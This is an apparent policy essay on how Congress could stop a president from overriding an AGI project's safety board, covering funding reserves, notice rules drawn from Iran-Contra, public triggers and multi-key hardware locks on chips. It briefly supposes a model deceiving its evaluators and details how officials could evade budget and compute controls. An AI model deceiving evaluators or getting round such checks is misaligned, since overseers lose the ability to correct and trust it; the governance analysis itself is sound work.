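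In late August 2025, Trump proposed canceling $4.9 billion in foreign aid about a month before it was due to expire. Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to spend the money. On September 26, the Supreme Court blocked his order 6–3, which let the administration keep withholding $4 billion. In the passage Raw Story quotes, the Court found that the government had "made a sufficient showing" that the 1974 act precluded the aid groups' lawsuit. It also gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs. It did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal. Public Citizen (2025) called the Supreme Court's order an invitation to keep impounding funds illegally.

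### What happened in 2026

Trump repeated the maneuver on September 25, 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year. He announced that he was canceling about $810 million from 11 accounts, this time mostly for domestic programs. The House was already away until November, as the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) points out, so Congress could not realistically have acted. On September 29, the day before most of the money expired, GAO told Congress in its *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the president "may not force the expiration of budget authority".

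Housing groups, education grant recipients and a coalition of states sued. Judge Jia Cobb paused the deadline on $56 million for housing counseling, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). The housing groups could show an injury more easily because they stood to receive that money. The Supreme Court relied on foreign affairs in 2025, and that reasoning may also carry less weight in a case about housing.

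The 1974 act lets the head of GAO sue when the executive will not release money, but GAO did not sue over either cancellation. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the "biggest problem" was that GAO had only an acting director, who was wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. Her remark appears in fedbudgetguy's chronology, *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*. In 2025 House Republicans had advanced a bill to cut GAO's budget by about $500 million and bar it from bringing such suits, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025).

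Congress did little to prevent a repeat. In January the Senate rejected a permanent ban on pocket rescissions. Lawmakers put dozens of spending restrictions into that winter's appropriations laws, but the budget office responded that none compromised its authority. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved* reports that Representative Brendan Boyle has proposed requiring the budget office to release money at least 90 days before it expires.

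Congress could also fund a safety board outside annual appropriations, as it does the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, but its director has to request it. The acting director, Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, declined to do so, relying on a November 2025 Justice Department opinion that the Federal Reserve had to be making a profit first. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) reports that three district courts had rejected that reading by late September 2026. Congress should make payments to an AGI board automatic, so that an official chosen by the president cannot stop them by not requesting them.

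### A $4 billion reserve

Suppose Congress gives the Pentagon $20 billion for a national AGI project in the fiscal year beginning October 1, 2027, and wants 20 percent, or $4 billion, to go to safety. By September 1, 2028, the project has committed the other $16 billion, but the safety teams have committed only $1 billion because the budget office released their money slowly. The president wants the remaining $3 billion for a training run.

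If the law gives the project a single sum and only a committee report mentions the $4 billion for safety, the director can legally reprogram $3 billion of it that morning, leaving safety with 5 percent of the project's money for the year instead of 20 percent. The committees may protest and cut his budget next year.

A plain statutory minimum is harder to get around. If the statute reserves "not less than" $4 billion for safety, the director cannot lawfully reprogram the $3 billion. He might relabel part of the run as safety research, arguing that the project needs a stronger model to test its safeguards. The Pentagon might also transfer the money to another research account and pay for the run from there. The transfer would fit under a ceiling of $8 billion if the Pentagon had not already used most of that allowance, and the secretary could call a rival's progress an unforeseen military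 requirement. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a general power to transfer money overrides a specific minimum. After the border wall case, it is also unclear who could ask a court to decide.

Congress could instead write that $4 billion is available only for safety research and that nobody may transfer it, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Defining safety research in the statute would make relabeling harder. To spend the money on anything else, the president would have to violate the statute openly. The troop payments suggest that some officials would do this, but an accountant who approved $3 billion for the run would risk a felony charge for something much less popular than paying soldiers.

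Even this clause does not stop the run, because the Pentagon could leave the safety reserve alone and transfer $3 billion into the project from, say, an aircraft program. To block the run, Congress would have to bar money from this or any other law, including the transferred aircraft money, from paying for a covered training run until the board approves it.

The president can also withhold the $3 billion, which would punish the safety teams even though it would not pay for the run. None of the three wordings clearly prevents this. If the money is available for only one year, a rescission message on September 1 freezes it until it expires on September 30. GAO would object, but the safety teams would struggle to sue because they are part of the executive.

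Two-year money would last until September 30, 2029. The freeze would end months before then, and the 1974 act does not let a president propose canceling the same money again after he has released it. But he could avoid this limit by releasing the money slowly and sending his first proposal to cancel it in August 2029. Two-year money can also be diverted for longer. The research funds were available to pay the troops in October 2025 only because they had not expired.

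Congress could reduce both risks by requiring the project to commit the reserve early, for instance through contracts with outside laboratories by the end of March. The president can freeze only money the government has not yet committed. He could still cancel the contracts, but a laboratory would then have a definite loss to sue over.

### Computing time and staff

Appropriations law offers little protection for the chips and experienced researchers that the safety teams need more than money. The Antideficiency Act controls obligations, which the Congressional Research Service defines as commitments that make the government legally liable to pay, and expenditures, which it defines as outlays from the Treasury. A manager who moves chips the government already owns to a different job incurs no obligation and makes no expenditure.

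Suppose the project has 100,000 chips, 20,000 of them bought with safety money. On the first of the president's 14 days, a manager assigns all 20,000 to the training run. No money moves between accounts, and the budget reports still show that the safety teams received every dollar. The safety teams' lawyers could object that the project is misusing equipment bought for safety, but the manager would answer that government offices routinely share equipment.

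Even a law that reserved 20 percent of the project's computing time for the safety teams might not help if it measured the share over a year. Running continuously, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, of which the safety teams would get about 175 million. Taking all their chips for a 14-day run would use 6.7 million chip-hours, less than 4 percent of their annual share. The project could return those hours later in the year and comply with the law, even though the safety teams had no chips during the run. A daily minimum would be much stronger, but it would also need to specify the type of chip, or the safety teams might receive their full share on the oldest machines.

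A company's pledge of computing power can be weak protection for a safety team. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superhuman AI 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to this and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The pledge had no legal force and no yearly schedule. A statute could provide both, but someone outside management would still have to check the machines' usage logs. A technical lock could enforce the share more directly.

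Senior staff are even easier to divert. The project's director can ask the ten best safety researchers to help with the training run for two weeks while they stay on the safety payroll, and some of them may want to go. A law could require a minimum number of full-time safety staff, but it could not easily make the project assign its best people to safety.

### The executive's case for flexibility

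Congress often sets an agency's budget more than a year before the agency spends the money, and AI can change a lot in a year. Congress also often passes budgets late. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) found that the Pentagon has operated under stopgap funding in 37 of the last 49 years, and that this caused delays and raised costs. Stopgap laws generally forbid agencies to start new programs. If a model began to deceive its evaluators in October, a rigid budget might keep the project from paying for a new kind of test until January.

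The safety teams may also be unable to spend $4 billion well. If they lose any money they haven't spent by September 30, they have a reason to buy equipment they don't need. Some of the spending Trump canceled in 2026 looked wasteful even to his critics. The Cato Institute's *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* (2026) agreed with the cuts but not the method, and warned that a president could use the same method against inspectors general, who together cost about $4 billion a year.

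Vought claims more broadly that presidents used the power to impound funds for 200 years. Presidents did sometimes decline to spend money, especially when a program cost less than expected. But the Justice Department itself has rejected an inherent presidential power to impound, as House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Fact Sheet on Pocket Rescissions* correctly notes. Past impoundments are also weak support for ignoring a statute that Congress passed to end the practice.

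The practical arguments are stronger, but they don't require letting the president take the reserve. Congress can set a minimum without a maximum, so that the project can move more money into safety. It can make the money available for several years, to avoid a rush to spend it before the fiscal year ends in September. It can also let the safety board release money the teams cannot use. The president would then get that money if the board agreed that safety did not need it, but this would give him another reason to want a board that does what he asks.

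## Notice to Congress and to the public

Congress cannot cut funding for a training run, and nobody can ask a court to stop it, without knowing about it. Since 1974 Congress has tried to write rules that require notice even when a president prefers secrecy, mainly for covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its own role.

### The rules for covert action

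The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation until the president had found it important to national security, a determination that became known as a finding. The president then had to report the operation "in a timely fashion" to as many as eight committees of Congress, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in 1980. A president who had made a finding could not easily deny approving the operation.

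In April 1980 President Carter sent troops to rescue American hostages in Tehran, and told the intelligence committees only after the mission had failed. Most members accepted the need for secrecy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. But Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought the late notice showed distrust. He suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

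The Intelligence Oversight Act, which Congress passed later that year, replaced the eight committees with two, one in each house, and set three levels of notice:

1. The president normally informs both intelligence committees before the operation starts.
2. In "extraordinary circumstances" affecting vital interests, he may inform only eight people: the two party leaders in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.
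3. If he informs nobody in advance, he must tell the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he waited.

The Act gave Congress no power to veto an operation. It also deliberately left the timing of notice vague to win the executive's agreement, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later acknowledged in *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988).

### Iran-Contra

In the summer of 1985 President Reagan let Israel sell American-made missiles to Iran, hoping Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) found that Israel shipped 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September and 18 anti-aircraft missiles in November. One hostage came home. Reagan signed no finding before these shipments and did not notify Congress. His secretaries of state and defense, George Shultz and Caspar Weinberger, objected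 repeatedly, and Weinberger warned that the sales were illegal, but neither told Congress.

National security adviser John Poindexter testified that Reagan signed a finding on December 5 that approved the November shipment after the fact. Reagan said he did not recall it. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Poindexter kept the document in his safe for a year and then tore it up. He testified that its disclosure would have embarrassed the president.

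Reagan signed a new finding on January 6, 1986. The CIA's general counsel pointed out that sales through Israel might violate the law on arms exports. On the attorney general's advice, Reagan decided to sell the missiles directly and signed another finding on January 17. In it, he instructed the CIA director, William Casey, not to report the finding to Congress until told otherwise. The lawyers had reviewed the sales with some care, but nobody outside the executive branch could check their conclusions.

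Later that year Casey promised to notify the Senate committee before any continuing covert operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time. He reportedly made this promise several months after the January finding, which the committee still did not know about (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

On November 3, 1986, the Beirut magazine *Ash-Shiraa* revealed the arms sales. By then, Congress had gone 290 days without notice of the January 17 finding, about 20 times as long as the president has in the 14-day case.

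Congress had also failed to get the truth by asking questions. It had banned military aid to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, from October 1984. Oliver North, a member of the National Security Council staff, kept them supplied with weapons, partly by raising money from foreign governments and later by using profits from the Iran sales. In August 1985 two committee chairmen read press reports about North and wrote to Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor. McFarlane's staff found several "problem documents" that supported the reports, but McFarlane withheld them and sent the chairmen false denials, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*.

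### What "timely" came to mean

Six weeks after the magazine's story, the Justice Department defended Reagan's silence in a legal opinion, *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986). The opinion concluded that "in a timely fashion" gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress, so he could wait until he judged that disclosure would no longer endanger the operation. The department admitted in a footnote that it had worked under urgent time pressure and had not tried to cover the arguments on both sides.

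This reading makes the duty almost meaningless for an operation without a clear end. An AGI project that trained one model after another could always claim to be at a delicate stage. The committees that investigated the affair objected that this reading "defeats the purpose of the law". They seem right, because Congress would hardly have required the president to explain late notice if the president could delay both the notice and the explanation until they no longer mattered.

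The independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, charged 14 people and convicted 11, mostly for lying to Congress or withholding information from it, destroying records, or financial crimes. Nobody was convicted for failing to report the January finding, so the prosecutions did not settle the question. Congress had exposed the facts quickly by giving North and Poindexter immunity for their televised testimony, but appeals courts overturned their convictions, two of the most important, because that testimony might have influenced witnesses.

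Secrecy also protected some defendants. The case against Joseph Fernandez, a CIA officer, collapsed when George H. W. Bush's administration refused to declassify information he needed for his defense, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*. Bush pardoned Weinberger and five others on December 24, 1992, twelve days before Weinberger's trial. Walsh's investigation took seven years and cost $40 million, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. An official deciding whether to hide a training run would have little reason to fear quick punishment.

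### The 1991 reforms

After the scandal, Reagan issued a directive that required written findings and barred retroactive ones. If the administration delayed telling Congress, a group of senior officials had to reconsider the delay every 10 days, but they could renew it indefinitely. Like any directive, it was easy to revoke or ignore. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that Reagan's chief of staff had claimed not to know about the earlier directive that was in force during the arms sales.

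The committee voted 13 to 2 for a bill that required notice within 48 hours of the president's approval. The bill allowed no exceptions to the deadline, but in the most sensitive cases the president could limit notice to four leaders. The administration opposed the deadline but accepted nearly everything else in the bill. The Senate passed it in 1988, but it never became law. When senators tried to use Congress's control of spending instead, the Justice Department (1989) argued that Congress could not make funding for covert action conditional on prior notice.

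Congress changed the law in 1991. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, requires a written finding that names every agency with a significant role. A finding cannot approve an operation that has already happened or authorize anyone to break a statute. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding. In an emergency, the president may decide first and write the finding within 48 hours. The law still sets no deadline for telling Congress. A president who gives no prior notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", as before.

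The lawmakers who negotiated the final bill said this meant "within a few days". Bush wrote to them that he expected to meet that standard but might withhold notice for longer on his own constitutional authority. Both sides could therefore claim the law supported them.

Congress made smaller changes in 2010. If the president tells only the eight leaders, he must give written reasons and, within 180 days, either inform the full committees or justify the restriction again. Meanwhile he must tell every committee member that a restricted notice exists and describe it in general terms.

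### Military operations in 2025 and 2026

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report in writing within 48 hours of doing so. The president must withdraw the forces after 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress authorizes the operation.

Trump has generally sent the written reports, but he has been less consistent about prior notice. The administration told Republican leaders before American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, who belong to the group of eight, said they had received no warning. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas without prior notice to Congress. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said notice would have endangered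 the mission, and Trump said Congress leaks.

The administration's argument about the raid is reasonable, because a leak could have killed the troops and Congress can decide little during an operation that lasts a few hours. But that argument does not explain why it was safe for only one party's leaders to know about the Iran strikes.

Trump also reported his first strike on an alleged drug boat, in September 2025, within 48 hours. The strikes continued past the resolution's 60-day limit. The administration argued that they were not "hostilities" under the resolution because the boats could not realistically harm American forces. It had followed the reporting rule, which required only a letter, but used this interpretation to avoid the time limit, which would have stopped the strikes.

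### A notice clause for overrides

The covert-action rules would not cover an unapproved training run in an American data center, because covert action means influencing conditions abroad. The law on special access programs, the Pentagon's most tightly guarded secret projects, comes closer to covering one. The Pentagon must generally notify the defense committees 30 days before it starts such a program. But the secretary can restrict later reports to a few senior members, and the law does not require notice each time someone overrules a safety official in the program.

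Congress would therefore need to write a notice clause for the override itself. It could copy the 1991 law's requirement for a written finding and forbid spending on a refused run until the president had signed one, so he could not add his approval later. The finding would state his reasons and legal basis, name the agencies and companies involved, and show engineers and contractors that the order came from him.

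The clause should also let the board send its own notice, because an overruled board has a strong reason to send it and the person who overruled the board might forget. An existing law on the Pentagon's inspector general works this way. The secretary of defense may block an investigation to protect certain secrets, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must later explain the decision.

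The event that starts the notice period matters as much as the number of hours in it. Suppose the board refuses to approve the run on day 0, the president signs an override on day 5, and the run starts on day 14.

| Notice rule | When Congress hears | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| "In a timely fashion" | When the president thinks it safe | Possibly none before it ends |
| Within 48 hours of the run's start | Day 16 | The run is already two days old |
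| Within 48 hours of the override | Day 7 | Congress has seven days |
| Within 24 hours of the board's refusal | Day 1 | Congress has 13 days |
| Within 48 hours of the override, then a 30-day wait | Day 7 | The run cannot lawfully start before day 37 |

A 48-hour rule could therefore give Congress a week or no time at all. Only the waiting period makes the run unlawful within the president's 14 days, so he would fight it much harder than the others. Congress uses similar waits for large arms sales, and *Chadha* did not forbid them. The Justice Department would probably answer that Congress cannot make a commander in chief wait a month in an emergency, which would raise again the constitutional arguments about statutory stop authority.

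### What a notified member can do

A leader who hears about the override on day 7 can object to the president in private. Representative Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who served on the House intelligence committee, said he had once persuaded George W. Bush to change a policy this way. Leaders can also threaten to cut next year's budget, but the run starts next week, before any cut would take effect.

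Members of Congress may have trouble judging what they hear in restricted briefings. Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that members briefed this way on President Bush's surveillance without FISA court orders could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. After a briefing on the program in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he could not evaluate it without help from staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the surveillance continued.

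A safety case for a new AI model would be at least as hard to assess in one briefing. A notice clause should therefore let each leader bring a cleared technical adviser and read the board's refusal, including any dissent. It should also let board members answer questions without their superiors' permission. Administrations of both parties have claimed that the president can control whether employees give classified information to Congress, so this right would probably need defending.

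Members of Congress can lawfully make a secret public, though not easily. Under a 1976 resolution, the Senate intelligence committee can vote to release classified information. The president has five days to object, and if he does, the full Senate can decide in a closed session. In the example, if the committee voted on day 8, the five days would end on day 13, one day before the run. The House intelligence committee used a similar rule in 2018 to release a memo about the FBI, but Trump wanted that memo published and did not object.

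One member could also read the notice aloud in Congress. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for what they say there, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1972 after Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Colleagues could still punish a member who did this or remove them from the committee. A member would have to be very sure of the danger to take that risk, which would be hard after a restricted briefing.

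### Publishing the fact automatically

A public trigger avoids leaving that decision to one member. It is a rule requiring that a specified fact be published automatically when something happens, such as a model crossing a danger threshold or the president overriding the board. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that government systems automatically flag suspicious AI behavior to courts or congressional committees. A public trigger would also inform voters. The paper also calls for oversight of any classified government-led project.

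The public notice could be one sentence stating that on a certain date the president authorized a training run the board had refused to approve. It need not describe the model, its size or the reasons for the refusal. Congress already requires the government to publish the total intelligence budget each year without revealing what the money buys. The 2010 rule that every committee member be told about a restricted notice rests on the same idea, though it does not extend to the public.

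Telling Congress that a complaint exists can lead to its release, even when its contents are at first withheld. In August 2019 a CIA officer filed a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that he did not have to forward it. On September 9 the intelligence agencies' inspector general, Michael Atkinson, wrote to the intelligence committees and told them only that the complaint existed. The complaint was public 17 days later. Press reports and a House controlled by the other party helped, but without Atkinson's letter the committees would not have known what to ask for.

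Seventeen days would still be too slow in the 14-day case unless the trigger fired early. Publishing the board's refusal would give the most time, but members who knew every refusal would make headlines might become reluctant to refuse, or might write for the press. Publishing only the override protects their routine work and puts the pressure on the president instead of on the board.

False alarms are another reason to prefer the override as the trigger for public notice. Suppose a project runs 40 tests a year for dangerous abilities, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting one. If those results triggered notice, the project would publish two false alarms in an average year, and people would soon stop paying attention. Managers might also weaken the tests to avoid bad publicity. An override has a signature and a date, so it is much harder to report by mistake. The president's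 lawyers could still claim that no override had taken place, perhaps because the board's refusal fell outside its remit. If the two sides disagree, the published sentence should say that the board believes its refusal was overridden.

Someone also has to publish the sentence. If the project's director has that power, the president can order him not to use it. If the board has it, the president can dismiss its members or classify the sentence. A body that answers to Congress would be safer. Under *Bowsher*, such a body cannot execute the law, but it could still receive reports and publish information, because doing so does not decide whether a run may go ahead.

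Each week, the board could send an office of Congress a certificate that nobody had overridden a refusal. If no certificate arrived, the office would publish that fact. A president who wanted to hide an override would have to make someone sign a false certificate, which is riskier than ordering people to say nothing. Certificates would sometimes be late for innocent reasons, so the office should give the board a day to correct the error before publishing.

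### The case for secrecy

The Justice Department's 1986 opinion quotes John Jay, an early defender of the Constitution, who argued that useful informants might trust the president to keep a secret but not a legislature. Carter's hostage rescue mission is a good modern example of the need for secrecy, since advance warning could have gotten the hostages and soldiers killed. An AGI project would also need secrecy, because a rival that learned a large training run was about to start would know when to try to steal the model or sabotage the data center.

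Announcing an override could also make a race worse. If a rival government learned that the president had overruled his own safety board, it might conclude that the United States was close to AGI and drop its own precautions to keep up. It might propose talks instead, but nobody could rely on that.

These arguments are much stronger against publishing technical details than against telling a few leaders. The 1986 opinion relies on the president's power over diplomacy and operations abroad. It accepts that presidents have sometimes met constitutional obstacles when they pursued foreign policy through actions at home, and a training run in an American data center would be one such action. In the Iran affair, secrecy kept Congress and the American public from learning about the missile sales, but the hostile Iranian government knew about them because it was the buyer.

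The danger from sabotage also fades with time, so Congress could require that its own leaders be told at once and the public a little later. It could model this on the rule for public companies, which must generally disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay disclosure for up to 30 days at a time if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety. For an override, Congress could allow one short delay, require the president to request it in writing, and let the eight leaders see the request. Thirty days would be too long, because a run that started on day 14 could finish before the public heard of it.

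## Control of compute by several key-holders

Under a notice clause, Congress learns of an override, but the project's engineers can still start the run. Some researchers have proposed building the veto into the hardware, so that the chips for a large training run stay locked until several separate parties have used their keys. The president could still order the staff to begin, but his order alone would not unlock the chips.

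*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described an early version, in which several parties would jointly control a "start switch" through digital votes and vetoes. It called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

### How a shared key works

Threshold control requires keys from at least k of n holders before an action can proceed. With five holders and a threshold of four, any four can start a run and any two can block it. A five-member board with a four-vote supermajority rule has the same arithmetic, but its veto works only if the project's staff respect the vote, whereas locked chips stay locked even if the staff want to proceed.

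One method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a single key among the holders. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. If four holders must agree, the designers use a curve that takes four points to determine.

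The drawback is that once four holders combine their points, somebody has the whole key and could use it again. A multisignature scheme avoids this because each holder signs the request separately and the chips count the valid signatures. A licensed training run might then go as follows:

1. The project describes the run it wants, including its size, and gives the holders the safety case.
2. Each holder who agrees signs that description with a private key.
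3. The chips check the signatures against a list of holders stored in their hardware.
4. If at least four signatures are valid, the chips unlock a fixed amount of computing.
5. Once the project has used that amount, the chips stop or slow down until the holders sign again.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such licenses to temporary passwords. In a RAND scheme that Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a chip with an expired license runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. Suppose a run takes 14 days at full speed and each license covers three days' work. If the key-holders sign the first license and refuse the second, the remaining 11 days of work would take 1,100 days, or about three years.

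### Permission and objection

A lock that stops the chips unless the key-holders renew permission is harder for the president to bypass than an off switch, which lets the chips run until someone objects. He could keep anyone from using an off switch by hiding the run from the holders, dismissing them or cutting off their communications. If the chips need fresh signatures every three days, none of these steps helps him, because he still lacks the signatures.

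Recent bills in Congress propose off switches for AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced models to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an emergency button bill on September 16, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. These bills deal with a model that goes out of control, and they would do little against a president who wants the run to continue, because Homeland Security works for him and a company under pressure can choose not to use its switch.

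Expiring licenses create a different danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers several governments jointly setting the rules that AI chips enforce. If every government must sign each update, one holdout could cause all the chips to lock and then demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, perhaps a majority, extend the existing rules. That seems sensible for software updates, but for a training run it would let a president who had once obtained four signatures continue with only three, even if the model had begun to behave dangerously. An AGI statute should require the same four keys for each renewal.

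### What nuclear weapons locks guard against

The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, many of them on allied bases. The armed forces also follow a two-person rule, under which nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In a Minuteman missile launch center, two officers must turn their keys together, and normally a second crew miles away must do the same.

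These measures protect against a thief, an ally acting on its own or a deranged officer, but not against an order from the president, who alone has the authority to use nuclear weapons. The officers who pass on his order check that it really comes from him. Neither the secretary of defense nor Congress can veto it, and the codes that unlock the weapons go down the chain of command with the order. If an AGI project copied this arrangement exactly, the lock would prevent its engineers from training a model without the president's authorization but would not constrain the president.

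AI developers face a similar limit when they use two-person control to protect a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends it for operations on the weights, mainly to reduce the risk from a single disloyal employee. But two loyal employees with the same orders can approve any operation. Key-holders can restrain a president only if enough of them do not take orders from him.

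The custodians of a lock must also want it to work. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the Minuteman unlocking codes set to eight zeros for years because it feared that real codes would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

### What engineers could build in 2026

Early estimates were optimistic. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggested that some existing chips could support licensing within a year, using security features that Nvidia's H100 already appeared to have. The paper presented this as a partial solution.

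Two years later Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rated signed licenses built on existing commercial security features as near-term, but versions that could resist a government with physical access to the chips still needed research and development. Control of a training run by several parties was rated "speculative". Ansari found no prototype, and nobody had settled how to choose the key-holders, manage their keys or deal with one who failed to respond.

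Licensing by the amount of work would need hardware that measures computing on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that this hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to deploy widely. If the work began in January 2027, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A national project might not have to wait as long, because at first it would need locks only on its own chips. But a president in a race would be unlikely to delay the project for years until the locks were ready.

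Congress is closer to requiring a much simpler feature. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House committee's version would require location checks on advanced chips and reports of suspected diversion, and would have the Commerce Department study further safeguards. A chip that can prove its identity and location has part of what a licensing system needs, but the bill would not let anyone refuse a training run in the United States.

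Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national project explore chips with built-in regulatory controls, mainly to verify future international agreements. Until such chips exist, the project could use software that blocks any large run without four signatures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that many cloud companies already use similar software to enforce rules in their data centers. The software would be quicker to build than the chips but easier to change, and the people able to change it would work for the project.

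Another proposal would remove the need for key-holders. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a plan to stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, as two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A president would then have no key-holder to pressure. But the plan calls for a pause of perhaps ten years while governments phase out the older chips, so it would suit a country that wanted to stop training frontier models better than one that wanted a board to approve safe runs.

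### Choosing the holders

The safety board is the obvious first key-holder, since it would already have examined the safety case. The board should hold one key as a body, rather than one per member. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss all five members, so if each had a key, every key would be held by someone he can replace.

Congress is a poor candidate for key-holder because *Chadha* and *Bowsher* suggest that neither a congressional committee nor an officer whom Congress can remove could hold a key to an executive program. But Congress can decide who holds the keys and then approve a particular run by passing a law.

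A judge with life tenure would be much harder for the president to control, and could sign after finding that the safety case met the statutory standard. But without technical staff, the judge might do little more than check that the paperwork was complete.

The chipmaker and an independent auditor could also hold keys. Companies have the technical skill, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says most major AI laboratories can already "pull the plug" on their systems (Rai, *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*). But the government can pressure companies through their contracts and the Defense Production Act, and a chipmaker would probably want the project to keep buying chips.

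A president cannot dismiss an allied government or give it orders. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, proposes a joint project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If it proved technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

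Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once the project has built AGI. The kill switches still depend on somebody objecting in time, and half of the computing power would be on American soil. Splitting the weights is stronger because it requires permission, but it protects only a model that already exists and would not stop the United States from training another one from scratch.

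An ally might still give way if the president threatened tariffs or the withdrawal of troops. It might also refuse to sign a safe run until it got something in return. Congress may not be able to let foreign governments veto a federal program by ordinary statute, so a treaty might be legally safer. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, but a president who did so here would still need the allies' signatures for a run.

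The power to change the list of key-holders matters as much as the keys. Holders retire, die and lose their keys, so the chips must have some way to accept new keys. If a president can add four holders of his choosing, he does not need to persuade any of the existing ones. Changing the list should therefore require at least as many signatures as starting a run.

### Five keys, four needed

Suppose a run needs approval from four of five key-holders. All five refuse at first, the president pressures them, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of yielding. Of the 32 equally likely combinations of answers, five contain exactly four approvals and one contains five, so the override succeeds in 6 of 32 cases, or 18.75 percent of the time.

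If the president already controls two keys, he needs only two of the other three holders to yield, which happens in four of the eight possible combinations, or 50 percent of the time. If all five holders yield or refuse together, they act as one holder, and his chance is again 50 percent.

The table compares thresholds. The last column shows how much each one obstructs safe runs, assuming each holder independently recognizes a safe run nine times out of ten.

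| Keys needed | Override succeeds: independent holders | Override succeeds: president controls two keys | Override succeeds: all five act together | Safe run gets approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 18.75% | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 50% | 59% |

Requiring all five keys gives the best protection against pressure but would block about two safe runs in five. A threshold of four is a reasonable compromise, although nearly one attempted override in five would succeed even if the holders acted independently. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that each holder has a 50 percent chance of yielding. If a frightening intelligence briefing raised that chance to 80 percent, the president would get the four keys 74 percent of the time.

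He could also keep asking. If he made five requests and every holder decided afresh each time, his chance of succeeding at least once would rise from 18.75 percent to about 65 percent. People are more consistent than this assumes, but the statute should still require new evidence before the project can resubmit a run that the holders have refused.

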